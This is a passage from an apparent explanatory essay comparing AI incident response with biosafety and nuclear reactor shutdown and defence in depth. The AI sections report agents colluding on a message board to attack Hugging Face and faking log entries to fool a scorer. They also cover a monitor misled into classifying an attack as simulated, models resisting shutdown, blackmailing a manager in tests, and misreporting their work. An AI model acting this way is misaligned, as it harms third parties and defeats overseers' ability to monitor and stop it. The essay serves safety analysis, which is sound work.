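Anthropic's incidents look a lot like laboratory accidents. Laboratory staff in Beijing wrongly thought they had killed their SARS virus, and Anthropic wrongly thought its test environment was offline. In both cases, people relied on a safeguard without checking that it was in place.

The attack on Hugging Face has no close equivalent in biology. A virus gets out of a building if someone makes a mistake or a part breaks, not by looking for a way out, and an air filter that works today will probably work about as well tomorrow. An agent that cannot finish its task may try one route after another, and on the message board a single agent's success became available to hundreds of others. The agents kept working on whichever barrier was still in the way. It is therefore unsafe to estimate the chance that several barriers all fail by multiplying their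 failure rates, as engineers can for two separate air filters.

Detection was poor in both fields, for different reasons. An infected laboratory worker often falls ill, which at least alerts a doctor, whereas the Medicare website kept working normally after the break-in. But Canadian scientists often cannot reconstruct how a germ reached someone, while OpenAI could use its records to trace an intrusion almost two months later.

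Some countries legally require laboratories to report accidents. The European Union similarly requires AI developers to report serious incidents, but only for models on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. That requirement would not cover the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because it was never on the market.

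So far, AI compares best on reversibility. The models ran on their developers' own computers, so the developers could stop them, and victims could change their passwords and rebuild their servers. Nobody can recall a virus spreading between people. However, OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down the whole family of models behind the attack and locked up their weights, and then found another version still running on July 29.

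Stolen or escaped weights would be much harder to deal with. Anthropic found that none of its models had tried to copy itself out of the company. If one had succeeded, stopping the test would have left the copy running, and the incident would have been more like a virus establishing itself in the wild.

A laboratory also intends to keep a dangerous virus inside permanently, while AI companies develop models to sell them. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI later tested how often models attacked outside systems during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. But those protections are separate from the weights, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

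### What developers can learn from logs and repeated tests

AI developers have two big advantages over biologists when something goes wrong. They can record everything an agent does, and they can return a model to an earlier point and run it again under identical conditions. Biologists can't replay a laboratory infection to find out whether different gloves would have prevented it.

Anthropic used this method to correct its own account. In July it had mostly blamed the faulty set-up, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Later, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself continued the attack in most of the repeats,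 so its restraint the first time may have been luck. Anthropic now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and were reckless, and that it should not have based such strong claims on their stated beliefs.

Complete records are of little use without effective review. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. A wider search of about 481 million records found no further break-ins as serious as the first four. One of the company's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as simulated.

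Agents can also tamper with records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they studied contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes they noticed were small and obvious experiments, and more careful ones would have been harder to spot. In the fakes they noticed, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. Logs are still better evidence than a laboratory worker's memory, but a developer has to keep them where the agent cannot alter them.

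### What outside investigators found

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

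Many of the agents wrote that the attack was wrong or outside their task and then joined it anyway. Their reasons included curiosity about the scorer and a tendency to help other agents. A few refused, and OpenAI reports that some took steps to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing soon took part. Safety training that works on most agents individually may not be enough if an agent that ignores it can recruit the others.

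The investigation was tightly limited. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which excluded the later break-in at OpenAI itself and, in practice, the warning signs of May and most of June. The investigators were not asked to judge the company's safeguards or its response. They could not run the main model, and they had so many records that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They admit that Sol may have made errors they did not catch, or even misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators judged that the company had removed little of importance.

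Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a "major warning shot" and possibly the last. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff, initially for eight weeks, to investigate Anthropic's own four incidents.

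### New safeguards

OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now puts risky code in more strongly isolated sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure should not let an agent out. Agents in the research environments that led to the Australian breaches get stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access.

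OpenAI's most useful change may be a rule about alerts. If staff receive an alert of the most serious kind and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. If the June 27 alert had counted as that serious, the staff on call would have needed to show it was a false alarm to let the test continue. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitors using lessons from this attack, so they may do worse on a different one.

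Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now uses a monitor that can block an escape attempt before it happens. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, to confirm that the task has a solution, and to tell the model plainly what it must not touch. Checking before every test is stricter than the yearly ventilation testing at many BSL-3 laboratories, but it is also much cheaper.

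To protect model weights, Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the systems that hold them. It has also set its computing clusters to block unapproved outgoing traffic. Much of this work started in April, before the company knew about any of the incidents, but Anthropic overlooked the tests that outside companies were running, where the break-ins happened.

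### A virologist's complaint

The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks that AI companies are getting away with conduct that would cause an outcry in her field. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells the year's events as if the companies were virology laboratories. In this version, one laboratory's virus infects a competitor and then the Australian government, other laboratories admit to leaks, and the laboratories continue to regulate themselves. She writes that real virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks."

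The satire exaggerates in places. The agents did not infect Australia's computers the way a virus infects a person, because the model stayed at OpenAI and did not multiply on the server. Rasmussen also describes her own profession too favorably. American biosafety rules still do not cover many private laboratories, and Fouchier altered his bird flu virus before the United States had a special review for such work.

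Her main point holds despite these objections. After the server crash on July 4, OpenAI investigated itself, decided that its repairs were good enough, and restarted the tests three days later. The attack on Hugging Face began that same week. An American university resuming risky work on a modified virus after an accident would normally need approval from its biosafety committee, which has outside members. A similar committee overseeing OpenAI's tests might also have missed the danger, but a member could have asked what the agents had been writing to each other.

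## How is a nuclear reactor kept safe and shut down?

Control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and can melt without cooling. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) therefore lists three fundamental safety functions: controlling the reaction, removing heat, and confining radioactive material. A plant must keep performing all three after it shuts down. Most power reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel, and other designs differ in many details.

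### Why anyone can control a chain reaction

When a slow neutron hits an atom of uranium-235, the atom usually splits into two smaller ones and releases heat and two or three more neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape from the core, other materials absorb some, and the rest split more uranium. Engineers describe the balance with the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. At k = 1 the power is steady, and below 1 the reaction dies out. At k = 1.001, every 1,000 neutrons lead to 1,001 in the next generation, so the power grows.

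A surplus of one in a thousand sounds harmless, but a generation can be extremely short. In one example from an IAEA training text, a neutron lasts about 60 microseconds, which allows about 16,667 generations per second. If every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, a k of 1.001 would multiply the power in one second by

1.001^16,667 ≈ 17 million

and the fuel would destroy itself long before a control rod could move.

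Reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late. They come from a few of the fragments that fission leaves behind, which release a neutron only when they decay, after anything from a fraction of a second to a few minutes. The average delay is 12.5 seconds, according to DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a US Department of Energy handbook. The average time between generations is then

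0.9935 × 0.00006 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.08 seconds

so a second contains only about 12 generations, and the power grows by about 1%. This simple average leaves out a quick initial jump of nearly a fifth, but after the jump the growth is slow enough for people and machines to respond.

The delay helps only as long as the reaction depends on the late neutrons. If the surplus exceeds about 0.65%, the immediate neutrons can keep the reaction growing by themselves, a condition called prompt criticality. In the IAEA text's example of a 1.2% surplus, the immediate neutrons alone would multiply the power about two and a half times every hundredth of a second. Some research reactors deliberately become prompt critical to produce brief pulses, but their special fuel stops the reaction as it heats up. A power reactor must never get close to prompt criticality, so designers limit how far and how fast any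 single fault, such as a control rod shooting out of the core, can speed up the reaction.

### How heating slows the reaction

In most power reactors, a rise in temperature slows the chain reaction without anyone intervening. This is called negative feedback. DOE's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* describes several kinds.

The fastest effect that limits a reactor's power happens in the fuel itself and begins as soon as the power rises. Most of the fuel is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons of particular energies, usually without splitting. When the fuel gets hotter, its atoms vibrate faster and can capture neutrons over a wider range of energies. This leaves fewer neutrons to split uranium-235.

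The water responds a few seconds later, because heat from the fuel takes time to reach it. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Water expands as it heats, leaving less of it between the fuel rods, so more neutrons are lost before they slow down. Steam bubbles have a similar effect because they displace water.

This protection depends on the reactor's design. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so in a reactor with too much water for its fuel, losing some of it would speed the reaction up. The extra power would heat the water further, which DOE calls a "dangerous cycle." Designers avoid this by using less water than would give the strongest reaction. U.S. regulations in the eCFR require a reactor's fast feedback to counteract a rapid increase in the reaction. In the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, steam bubbles sped the reaction up.

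Negative feedback also works in reverse, so cooling the water speeds up the reaction. In one DOE example, a drop of 5°F (about 3°C) raises k by roughly 0.04%. A reactor that is safely shut down while hot could therefore start up again as it cools, unless control rods or chemicals in the water absorb enough neutrons. Feedback limits sudden surges and gives operators time, but it cannot replace a shutdown system.

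### A scram, step by step

A scram is the rapid emergency shutdown of the chain reaction. In a typical pressurised water reactor, the most common type, it works like this:

1. Sensors measure the number of neutrons and the temperature, pressure and flow of the water. Many plants have four separate sets of sensors.
2. If at least two of the four sets show an unsafe value, the protection system triggers a scram. Operators can also trigger one by hand.
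3. Circuit breakers open and cut the electricity to the magnetic grips that hold the control rods above the fuel.
4. The rods fall into the core under their own weight, which takes two or three seconds. They contain materials such as boron or cadmium that absorb neutrons.
5. Power from fission drops below a tenth of its normal level almost at once. It then falls more slowly, because the late neutrons are still arriving. The slowest group of them halves about every 56 seconds.
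6. The turbine stops, and the operators check that the rods are fully in and that water is still cooling the fuel.

In a boiling water reactor, the rods enter from below, so water under high pressure pushes them up instead.

The third step makes the system fail-safe. The magnets need electricity to hold the rods up, so a power cut causes a scram. The eCFR requires protection systems to fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if they lose power or are disconnected.

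Requiring two of the four sets of sensors to agree keeps a single fault from causing a needless shutdown or preventing a necessary scram. Any broken sensor could shut down the plant if one set were enough, or block a scram if all four had to agree. The two-out-of-four rule also lets technicians take one set out of service to test it while the reactor runs.

American rules also require the protection system to start automatically. This matters because an unnecessary shutdown can cost a plant a day or more of electricity sales, which gives operators a reason to hesitate. The rules also limit the protection system's connections to the ordinary controls. Otherwise, a fault in the controls could raise the reactor's power and disable the scram at the same time.

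Some control rods may get stuck, so designers have to leave a margin for this. The reactor must also have a second way to control the reaction that works on a different principle. Pressurised water reactors use boric acid, which dissolves in the cooling water and absorbs neutrons throughout the core. It acts more slowly than the rods, but a bent rod or a jammed mechanism cannot block it.

### Why a scram does not end the danger

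The fragments left by fission are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. About 7% of the energy from an average fission is released later as this decay heat, according to DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*. After a scram, decay heat is nearly all the heat that remains, and control rods have no effect on it because radioactive decay does not depend on neutrons.

In 1948 the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published a simple approximation for decay heat. If a reactor has run at a power P₀ for T seconds, then t seconds after shutdown the decay heat is about

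P = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, of which about a third becomes electricity. Suppose it has run for a year. One hour (3,600 seconds) after a scram, the formula gives

0.0622 × 3,000 × (0.194 − 0.032) ≈ 30 megawatts

The same calculation for other times shows how slowly the heat fades.

| Time after the scram | Share of full power | Decay heat |
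|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6% | 180 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 1% | 30 megawatts |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 13 megawatts |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 7 megawatts |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 4 megawatts |

The formula is most reliable from about ten seconds to 100 days, so the first row is rough. The heat falls by only a little more than half between the first hour and the end of the first day, because some fragments decay within seconds and others take years.

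One per cent of full power is still 30 megawatts, enough to boil away about 48 tonnes of water an hour. A day after shutdown, the core could still boil away about 21 tonnes an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the top of the fuel is eventually exposed and overheats. At around 1,200°C, the metal tubes around the fuel react quickly with steam, producing hydrogen, which can explode, and more heat. The fuel itself melts at a higher temperature. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors scrammed successfully, but their fuel melted after the tsunami knocked out most of the power for cooling.

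DOE's *Decay Heat* (1992) calls decay heat a problem "peculiar to power generation by nuclear reactors," one that fossil fuel plants don't share. Operators can leave a gas plant once they shut off its fuel, but a reactor needs working pumps, water and usually electricity long after it stops generating power. Even after fuel is removed from the reactor, it normally spends years in a pool of water before it can go into dry storage.

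For this reason, American rules cover power supplies almost as extensively as control rods. A plant needs its own emergency supply, usually diesel generators and batteries, and two separate connections to the grid. The cooling systems must work with either the plant's own supply or the grid, even if one component fails. But the rules allow both grid connections to run through the same switchyard, so a fire or flood there could cut both and leave the plant dependent on its own generators.

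### Four physical barriers

Radioactive material from the fuel has to get through several barriers before it can reach the public:

- **The fuel** is a ceramic in the form of pellets about a centimetre wide, which trap most of the radioactive fragments.
- **The cladding** is a sealed metal tube around each stack of pellets. Its wall is less than a millimetre thick.
- **The pressure vessel and its pipes** hold the cooling water. The vessel's steel wall is often about 20 centimetres thick.
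- **The containment building** surrounds the vessel and is usually made of thick concrete with a steel lining.

The IAEA notes that some lists leave out the fuel and count only three barriers.

The reactor's containment has to withstand high internal pressure without leaking much, because a burst pipe can fill it with steam, whereas a BSL-4 laboratory is kept at low air pressure.

Overheating can damage the four barriers one after another, so they provide less protection than four independent barriers would. It can burst the cladding, melt the pellets, and eventually melt a hole in the vessel. Steam and hydrogen can then threaten the containment. Radioactive material can sometimes also escape through pipes that cross the containment wall if valves fail to close. The barriers therefore depend on the other two safety functions, controlling the reaction and removing heat.

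### Five levels of defence in depth

Defence in depth means having several successive, independent layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, by Drouin of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea to the trench warfare of the First World War. The NRC's predecessor applied it to reactors in the 1950s. A 1957 report concluded that even if an accident destroyed the core, the public would be safe unless two more lines of defence also failed.

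At first, defence in depth mainly meant physical barriers. It now includes the equipment, procedures and people that protect those barriers. The IAEA divides it into five levels, and the table shows how each might apply to a cooling-water pipe.

| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | The builders use good steel and careful welds, and inspectors look for cracks |
| 2 | Detect faults and control them | Instruments detect a small leak, pumps replace the lost water, and operators shut the reactor down normally |
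| 3 | Control an accident before the fuel melts | The pipe bursts, the reactor scrams, and emergency pumps send water into the core |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident | Emergency cooling fails and fuel melts, so staff spray water inside the containment to lower the pressure |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release | The authorities evacuate people nearby and hand out iodine tablets to protect their thyroid glands |

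Level 5 is partly outside the plant's control, since local and national authorities carry out most of an evacuation. It is meant for cases where all the engineering has failed. Including it is a useful admission that the engineers might be wrong, because a company certain of its first four levels would see no reason to pay for a fifth.

In *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017) describe how defence in depth grew to cover severe accidents and emergency measures outside the plant. They work for EDF, which runs France's nuclear reactors, and argue that Fukushima confirmed the value of the approach. That seems right about the principle, but the accident also showed that levels of defence that appear separate in the design can all depend on the same power supply.

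The IAEA wants the levels to be as independent as is reasonably practicable, especially levels 3 and 4. If a plant relies on one pump both to cool the core after a pipe break and to spray the containment if the core melts, it loses both levels when that pump fails. Some countries put extra equipment for preventing a meltdown in level 3, while others put it in level 4.

### Redundancy, independence and diversity

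Each level needs backups, and Drouin uses pumps to explain three principles for designing them.

**Redundancy** means having more than one component for the same job, such as several pumps instead of one. **Independence** means the components do not share what they need to work. The pumps might have separate pipes and stand in separate rooms, so that one fire or flood cannot stop them all. **Diversity** means the components work in different ways. For example, one pump might run on electricity and another on steam, so a power cut would stop only the first.

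Redundancy is the easiest of the three to add and the least useful by itself. Four identical pumps in one room protect against a worn bearing in one of them, but not against a flood or design mistake that affects all four.

Designers also have to meet the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still work after any one of its components fails. American rules count several failures caused by one event as a single failure, so two pumps that depend on the same cable do not count as backups for each other if the cable breaks.

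Many plants go further and install a second spare. Suppose that cooling the core takes two pumps and the plant has four. If one is out for maintenance and another fails to start, the remaining two are still enough. With only three pumps, the plant would have to shut down to service one or run for a while without a spare.

Bašić and Vrbanić (2016), in *International Context Regarding Application Of Single Failure Criterion (SCF) For New Reactors*, quote IAEA requirements that count an unwanted action as a failure, such as a valve opening when it should stay shut. The requirements also cover parts that do not move, such as pipes, unless the designers can justify treating their failure as very unlikely. American rules are less settled on this point. The general design criteria date from 1971 and still include a statement that their development is "not yet complete." The unfinished matters include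 failures of non-moving parts in fluid systems and the simultaneous failure of several backups for a shared reason.

The single-failure criterion is easy to check because an inspector can go through a diagram and remove one component at a time. But it treats all failures alike, whether they happen every year or once in a million years, and it does not require a system to survive two unrelated failures, so engineers also calculate how likely different combinations of failures are.

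### Design-basis accidents

No plant can withstand everything, so designers and regulators agree on a set of accidents, called design-basis accidents, that it must be able to handle. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (1999), from the American nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, reproduces the legal definition of "design bases," which includes the functions that each part must perform and the limits that designers must use.

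A standard example is a complete break in the largest pipe of the cooling system, with water pouring out of both ends. The designers assume that the plant has also lost its connection to the grid and that one safety component fails, perhaps a diesel generator that does not start. They must show that the remaining equipment keeps the fuel cool enough. American rules have long limited the cladding to about 1,200°C because hot cladding reacts with steam.

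If both diesel generators failed to start, the accident would be outside this design basis, even though the pipe break was the same. The plant might still survive, but the designers would not have had to prove that it would in the original analysis.

The list of accidents can also be wrong. For earthquakes and floods, the eCFR requires designers to consider the worst events in the area's historical record and to add a margin because the record is short and inexact. This is sensible, but the size of the margin depends on judgment because historical records are a poor guide to rare, extreme events.

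Newer standards also require designers to plan for "design extension conditions," which are more severe accidents, including some in which the core melts. The IAEA also requires designers to "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that would cause a large or early release of radioactive material. They must show that each such sequence is either physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely. The second claim is open to dispute because designers cannot test it by melting down a whole reactor.

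### Passive safety

Many newer reactors rely more on passive safety, which uses physical effects such as gravity instead of powered equipment or operators. Falling control rods are an old example. The main change in newer designs is that they also remove decay heat passively.

The AP1000, a large American reactor design used in the United States and China, has tanks of water above the core. In an accident, valves open and the water flows down to the fuel. Steam rises, condenses on the inside of the steel containment, and runs back down as water. Water from another tank on the roof wets the outside of the steel and carries the heat away. The system is meant to work for 72 hours without operators or outside power.

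In an older plant, staff might have to work out what has gone wrong, start pumps and restore electricity within hours, while alarms sound and some instruments give false readings. Passive cooling removes much of this work while decay heat is highest. By the end of the third day, the decay heat from a 3,000-megawatt core has fallen from 180 megawatts to about 10, but staff still have to refill the tank on the roof.

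Some passive systems also tend to fail gradually, whereas pumps and other active equipment can stop suddenly, according to the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), a report by its expert advisory group on small modular reactors. A small modular reactor produces less power than a conventional one, and factories can build much of it in advance. It also contains less radioactive material and produces less decay heat, which makes passive cooling easier. Some designers claim that serious accidents would be about ten times rarer than in large new plants.

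Claims about passive safety systems call for caution. Gravity is reliable, but the forces that move water without pumps are weak, so a partly blocked pipe or trapped gas can reduce the flow more than it would in a system with a strong pump. Many passive systems also need a valve to open once, and the valve can stick. Engineers have little operating experience with most of these designs.

Several small reactors on one site can also fail together, because they may share a control room or a pool of water, and an earthquake would shake them all at once. If a site has six reactors but its emergency plan covers an accident in only one, a failure of all six could release six times as much radioactive material as the plan allows for. The IAEA's advisers therefore want the analysis to cover the whole site.

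Regulators still have to decide how many of the usual safeguards such a reactor needs. In the IAEA Bulletin's *Nuclear Power and the Clean Energy Transition* (2020), Greg Rzentkowski, then the agency's director of nuclear installation safety, suggested that overlapping safety provisions "may not be appropriate" for small reactors, because these reactors depend less on safety systems and people. The advisory group was stricter four years later. It accepts that some designs may need fewer measures, and that "core melt" means little in a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. But it wants every design to start from all five levels and does not want designers to think they can drop one.

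The advisers have the better argument, at least for now. The evidence that a new reactor cannot have a severe accident comes mostly from the same analysis that produced the design. If that analysis contains a mistake, an emergency plan is one of the few protections that do not depend on it.

Safety also still depends on people. Some small reactors would heat homes, and the local heating companies running them may have no nuclear experience. Their staff would have less to do in an emergency, but they would still need to maintain valves, test instruments and notice when something was wrong. A newer set of American rules, in eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, bases the assessment of a plant's safety on its design features, human actions and management controls in combination. International standards do not yet fully cover the new designs, and IAEA (2025) set out a plan to revise its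 design standards for them.

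## Can an AI system be shut down as a reactor can?

A developer can stop a model on its own computers within hours, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the summer of 2026. But nobody has a reliable way to switch off copies that other people hold, and no authority can halt AI development worldwide. "Shutting down AI" can mean any of four things:

| What stops | Who can do it | How fast | Main cost |
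|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | The developer | Minutes, once somebody decides | Idle computers and a delay |
| A deployed model | The developer, sometimes on a government's order | Hours | Customers lose a service they may depend on |
| Copies held by others | Mostly whoever holds each copy | No reliable method exists | New chips and close monitoring of their owners |
| Development everywhere | Governments acting together | Probably years of negotiation | Lost benefits, and conflict with countries that refuse |

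### Stopping a training run

Training software adjusts a model's weights slightly in each of a huge number of steps. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, so they can stop after any step and resume later.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its work in stages. It began halting the hacking tests on July 19. It also suspended research in which its best models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, on the models it planned to release. It did not restart its largest run until August 28.

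By July 28, OpenAI had deactivated the internal research prototype behind most of the attack, encrypted its weights and barred researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can reverse these steps, which helps investigators but leaves the hazard in storage, like smallpox in a freezer. The company had also overlooked another version that was still running, which shows that even on its own computers, a developer can only stop the copies it knows about.

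The pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped development over safety, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Outside experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The delay may have hurt OpenAI more than the investigation or the monitoring, because its competitors kept working. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

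OpenAI's policy also called for a pause if a model reached "Critical" ability in cyberattacks. On August 7, the company decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level. The policy had only a brief effect, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks later.

### Withdrawing a model

The easiest time to withdraw a model is before anybody uses it. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but did not stay well enough within its instructions and permissions. It also sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of its work. No customer lost a tool they were relying on when the launch was cancelled. However, cancelling a release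 doesn't delete the model, so a company can still run it internally.

Anthropic had to withdraw two models that were already in use. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered it to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not easily sort its users by nationality, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), so it cut off all users that night. The department lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company began restoring access the next day, according to a notice that Willison (2026) quotes.

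So a government can get a frontier model withdrawn worldwide within hours, at least if the developer cooperates. But the department did this with a secret letter based on export rules, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the law is unsettled on whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. A regulator's authority to stop a malfunctioning model should not depend on the answer to that question.

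### Copies on other people's computers

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of a downloadable model because it could not take the weights back afterward, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Some downloadable models can run at home. Willison, a programmer, uses one called Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. The developer of such a model does not know who has copies and cannot send those copies a command to stop.

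This also limits what OpenAI achieved by locking up its prototype. OpenAI expects models from other developers, including some with public weights, to reach similar hacking abilities soon.

*How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) suggests controlling the chips instead. The most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips, which are very hard to make. Manufacturers could design each chip to do a limited amount of computing and then require a new cryptographic licence. If a regulator withheld the licence, the chip would stop running the model, even if the chip's owner had a copy of the weights.

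This proposal is the most similar to the electromagnets that hold up a reactor's control rods, because the system stops unless somebody keeps it running. It would do little about chips already in use or models that fit on a laptop. It would also give whoever issues the licences power over a large part of the economy.

### How close is this to a scram?

A scram relies on physics, and a reactor cannot learn how the release mechanism works or oppose it. Cutting a computer's electricity is an equally physical way to stop an AI model, but in practice developers use software commands. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A command to that cluster would have relied on machines the agents could control, whereas cutting the power would not have.

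A reactor's protection system also works without waiting for a person, and its control rods fall in two or three seconds. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. They then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the whole process can take an hour. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another set a six-minute deadline, a tenth of that hour, and told it to go ahead.

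OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. This would require monitors that rarely miss an attack and rarely stop harmless work. OpenAI's current system checks the model's internal activity, then passes suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. But a model's written reasoning does not always match its real aims. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said AI companies may need to slow down as monitoring becomes less reliable.

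### Do models resist being switched off?

Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but researchers disagree about why. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's sceptical review, discusses the most thorough test so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which they fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model was told that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems.

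The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

The models may have resisted shutdown to preserve themselves, or because their instructions conflicted and they treated finishing the maths as more important. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the second explanation on three models by telling them that, to comply, they should keep fetching problems, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a strong drive for self-preservation.

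A different experiment is harder to explain as confusion. Anthropic researchers had each model read a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a manager planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. However, the researchers designed the scenario to leave few other ways to prevent the shutdown, and the model may have treated it as fiction. In another version, it blackmailed the manager much more often when it said it believed the situation was real.

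Thorstad argues that none of this shows that models would resist shutdown when continuing would cause a catastrophe. The maths test involved no harm, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. That is a fair reading of the experiments, all of which used models from 2025 or earlier. But a 2% rate is less reassuring for a company that runs many agents at once. If 100 agents each had an independent 2% chance of resisting, the chance that at least one would do so is

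1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

or 87%. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

There is also a theoretical argument that capable agents will resist shutdown, because an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running. Thorstad replies that an agent may also care about what people want. A request to stop is evidence that something is going wrong, so an agent that cared about the outcome would have a reason to comply. This reply holds only if developers have succeeded in giving the agent such concerns, and whether they have is the point in dispute.

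Some researchers try to avoid the problem by training agents to be indifferent to how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in a simple game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to postpone the end. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game offers ten. An ordinary agent would learn to postpone the end and collect ten, while a fully indifferent one would choose each length half the time and average

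(1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5

coins. Thorstad thinks this is too high a price for a problem that may not exist. A needless scram also costs a power company money, but the indifferent agent would perform worse on ordinary tasks too, whenever running for longer was useful.

### What corresponds to decay heat

A reactor still needs cooling after an emergency shutdown, and shutting down an AI system can also cause problems, because the people who rely on it lose it immediately. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Those users mostly missed a familiar chatbot, but a hospital or power company that had built its systems around a model could not wait days to get it back.

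The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, tries to deal with this problem. It would require regulators writing the shutdown rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to make companies move essential services to a backup or an earlier model. These measures are the closest equivalent to a reactor's emergency cooling, and they too must be ready before the shutdown.

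Shutting down an agent also does not undo the actions it has already taken, which can continue to do harm. By the time OpenAI halted its tests, the agents had collected passwords and keys from Hugging Face's servers in four regions and copied some private data into a public collection. They had also used an account on another company's service to relay their traffic.

Engineers can calculate how quickly a reactor's decay heat will fall after shutdown, but nobody has a similar formula for the hazard that remains after an AI system is shut down. The worst case is that someone has copied the model's weights, because the copy does not lose its capabilities over time.

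### Yudkowsky and Soares on Chernobyl

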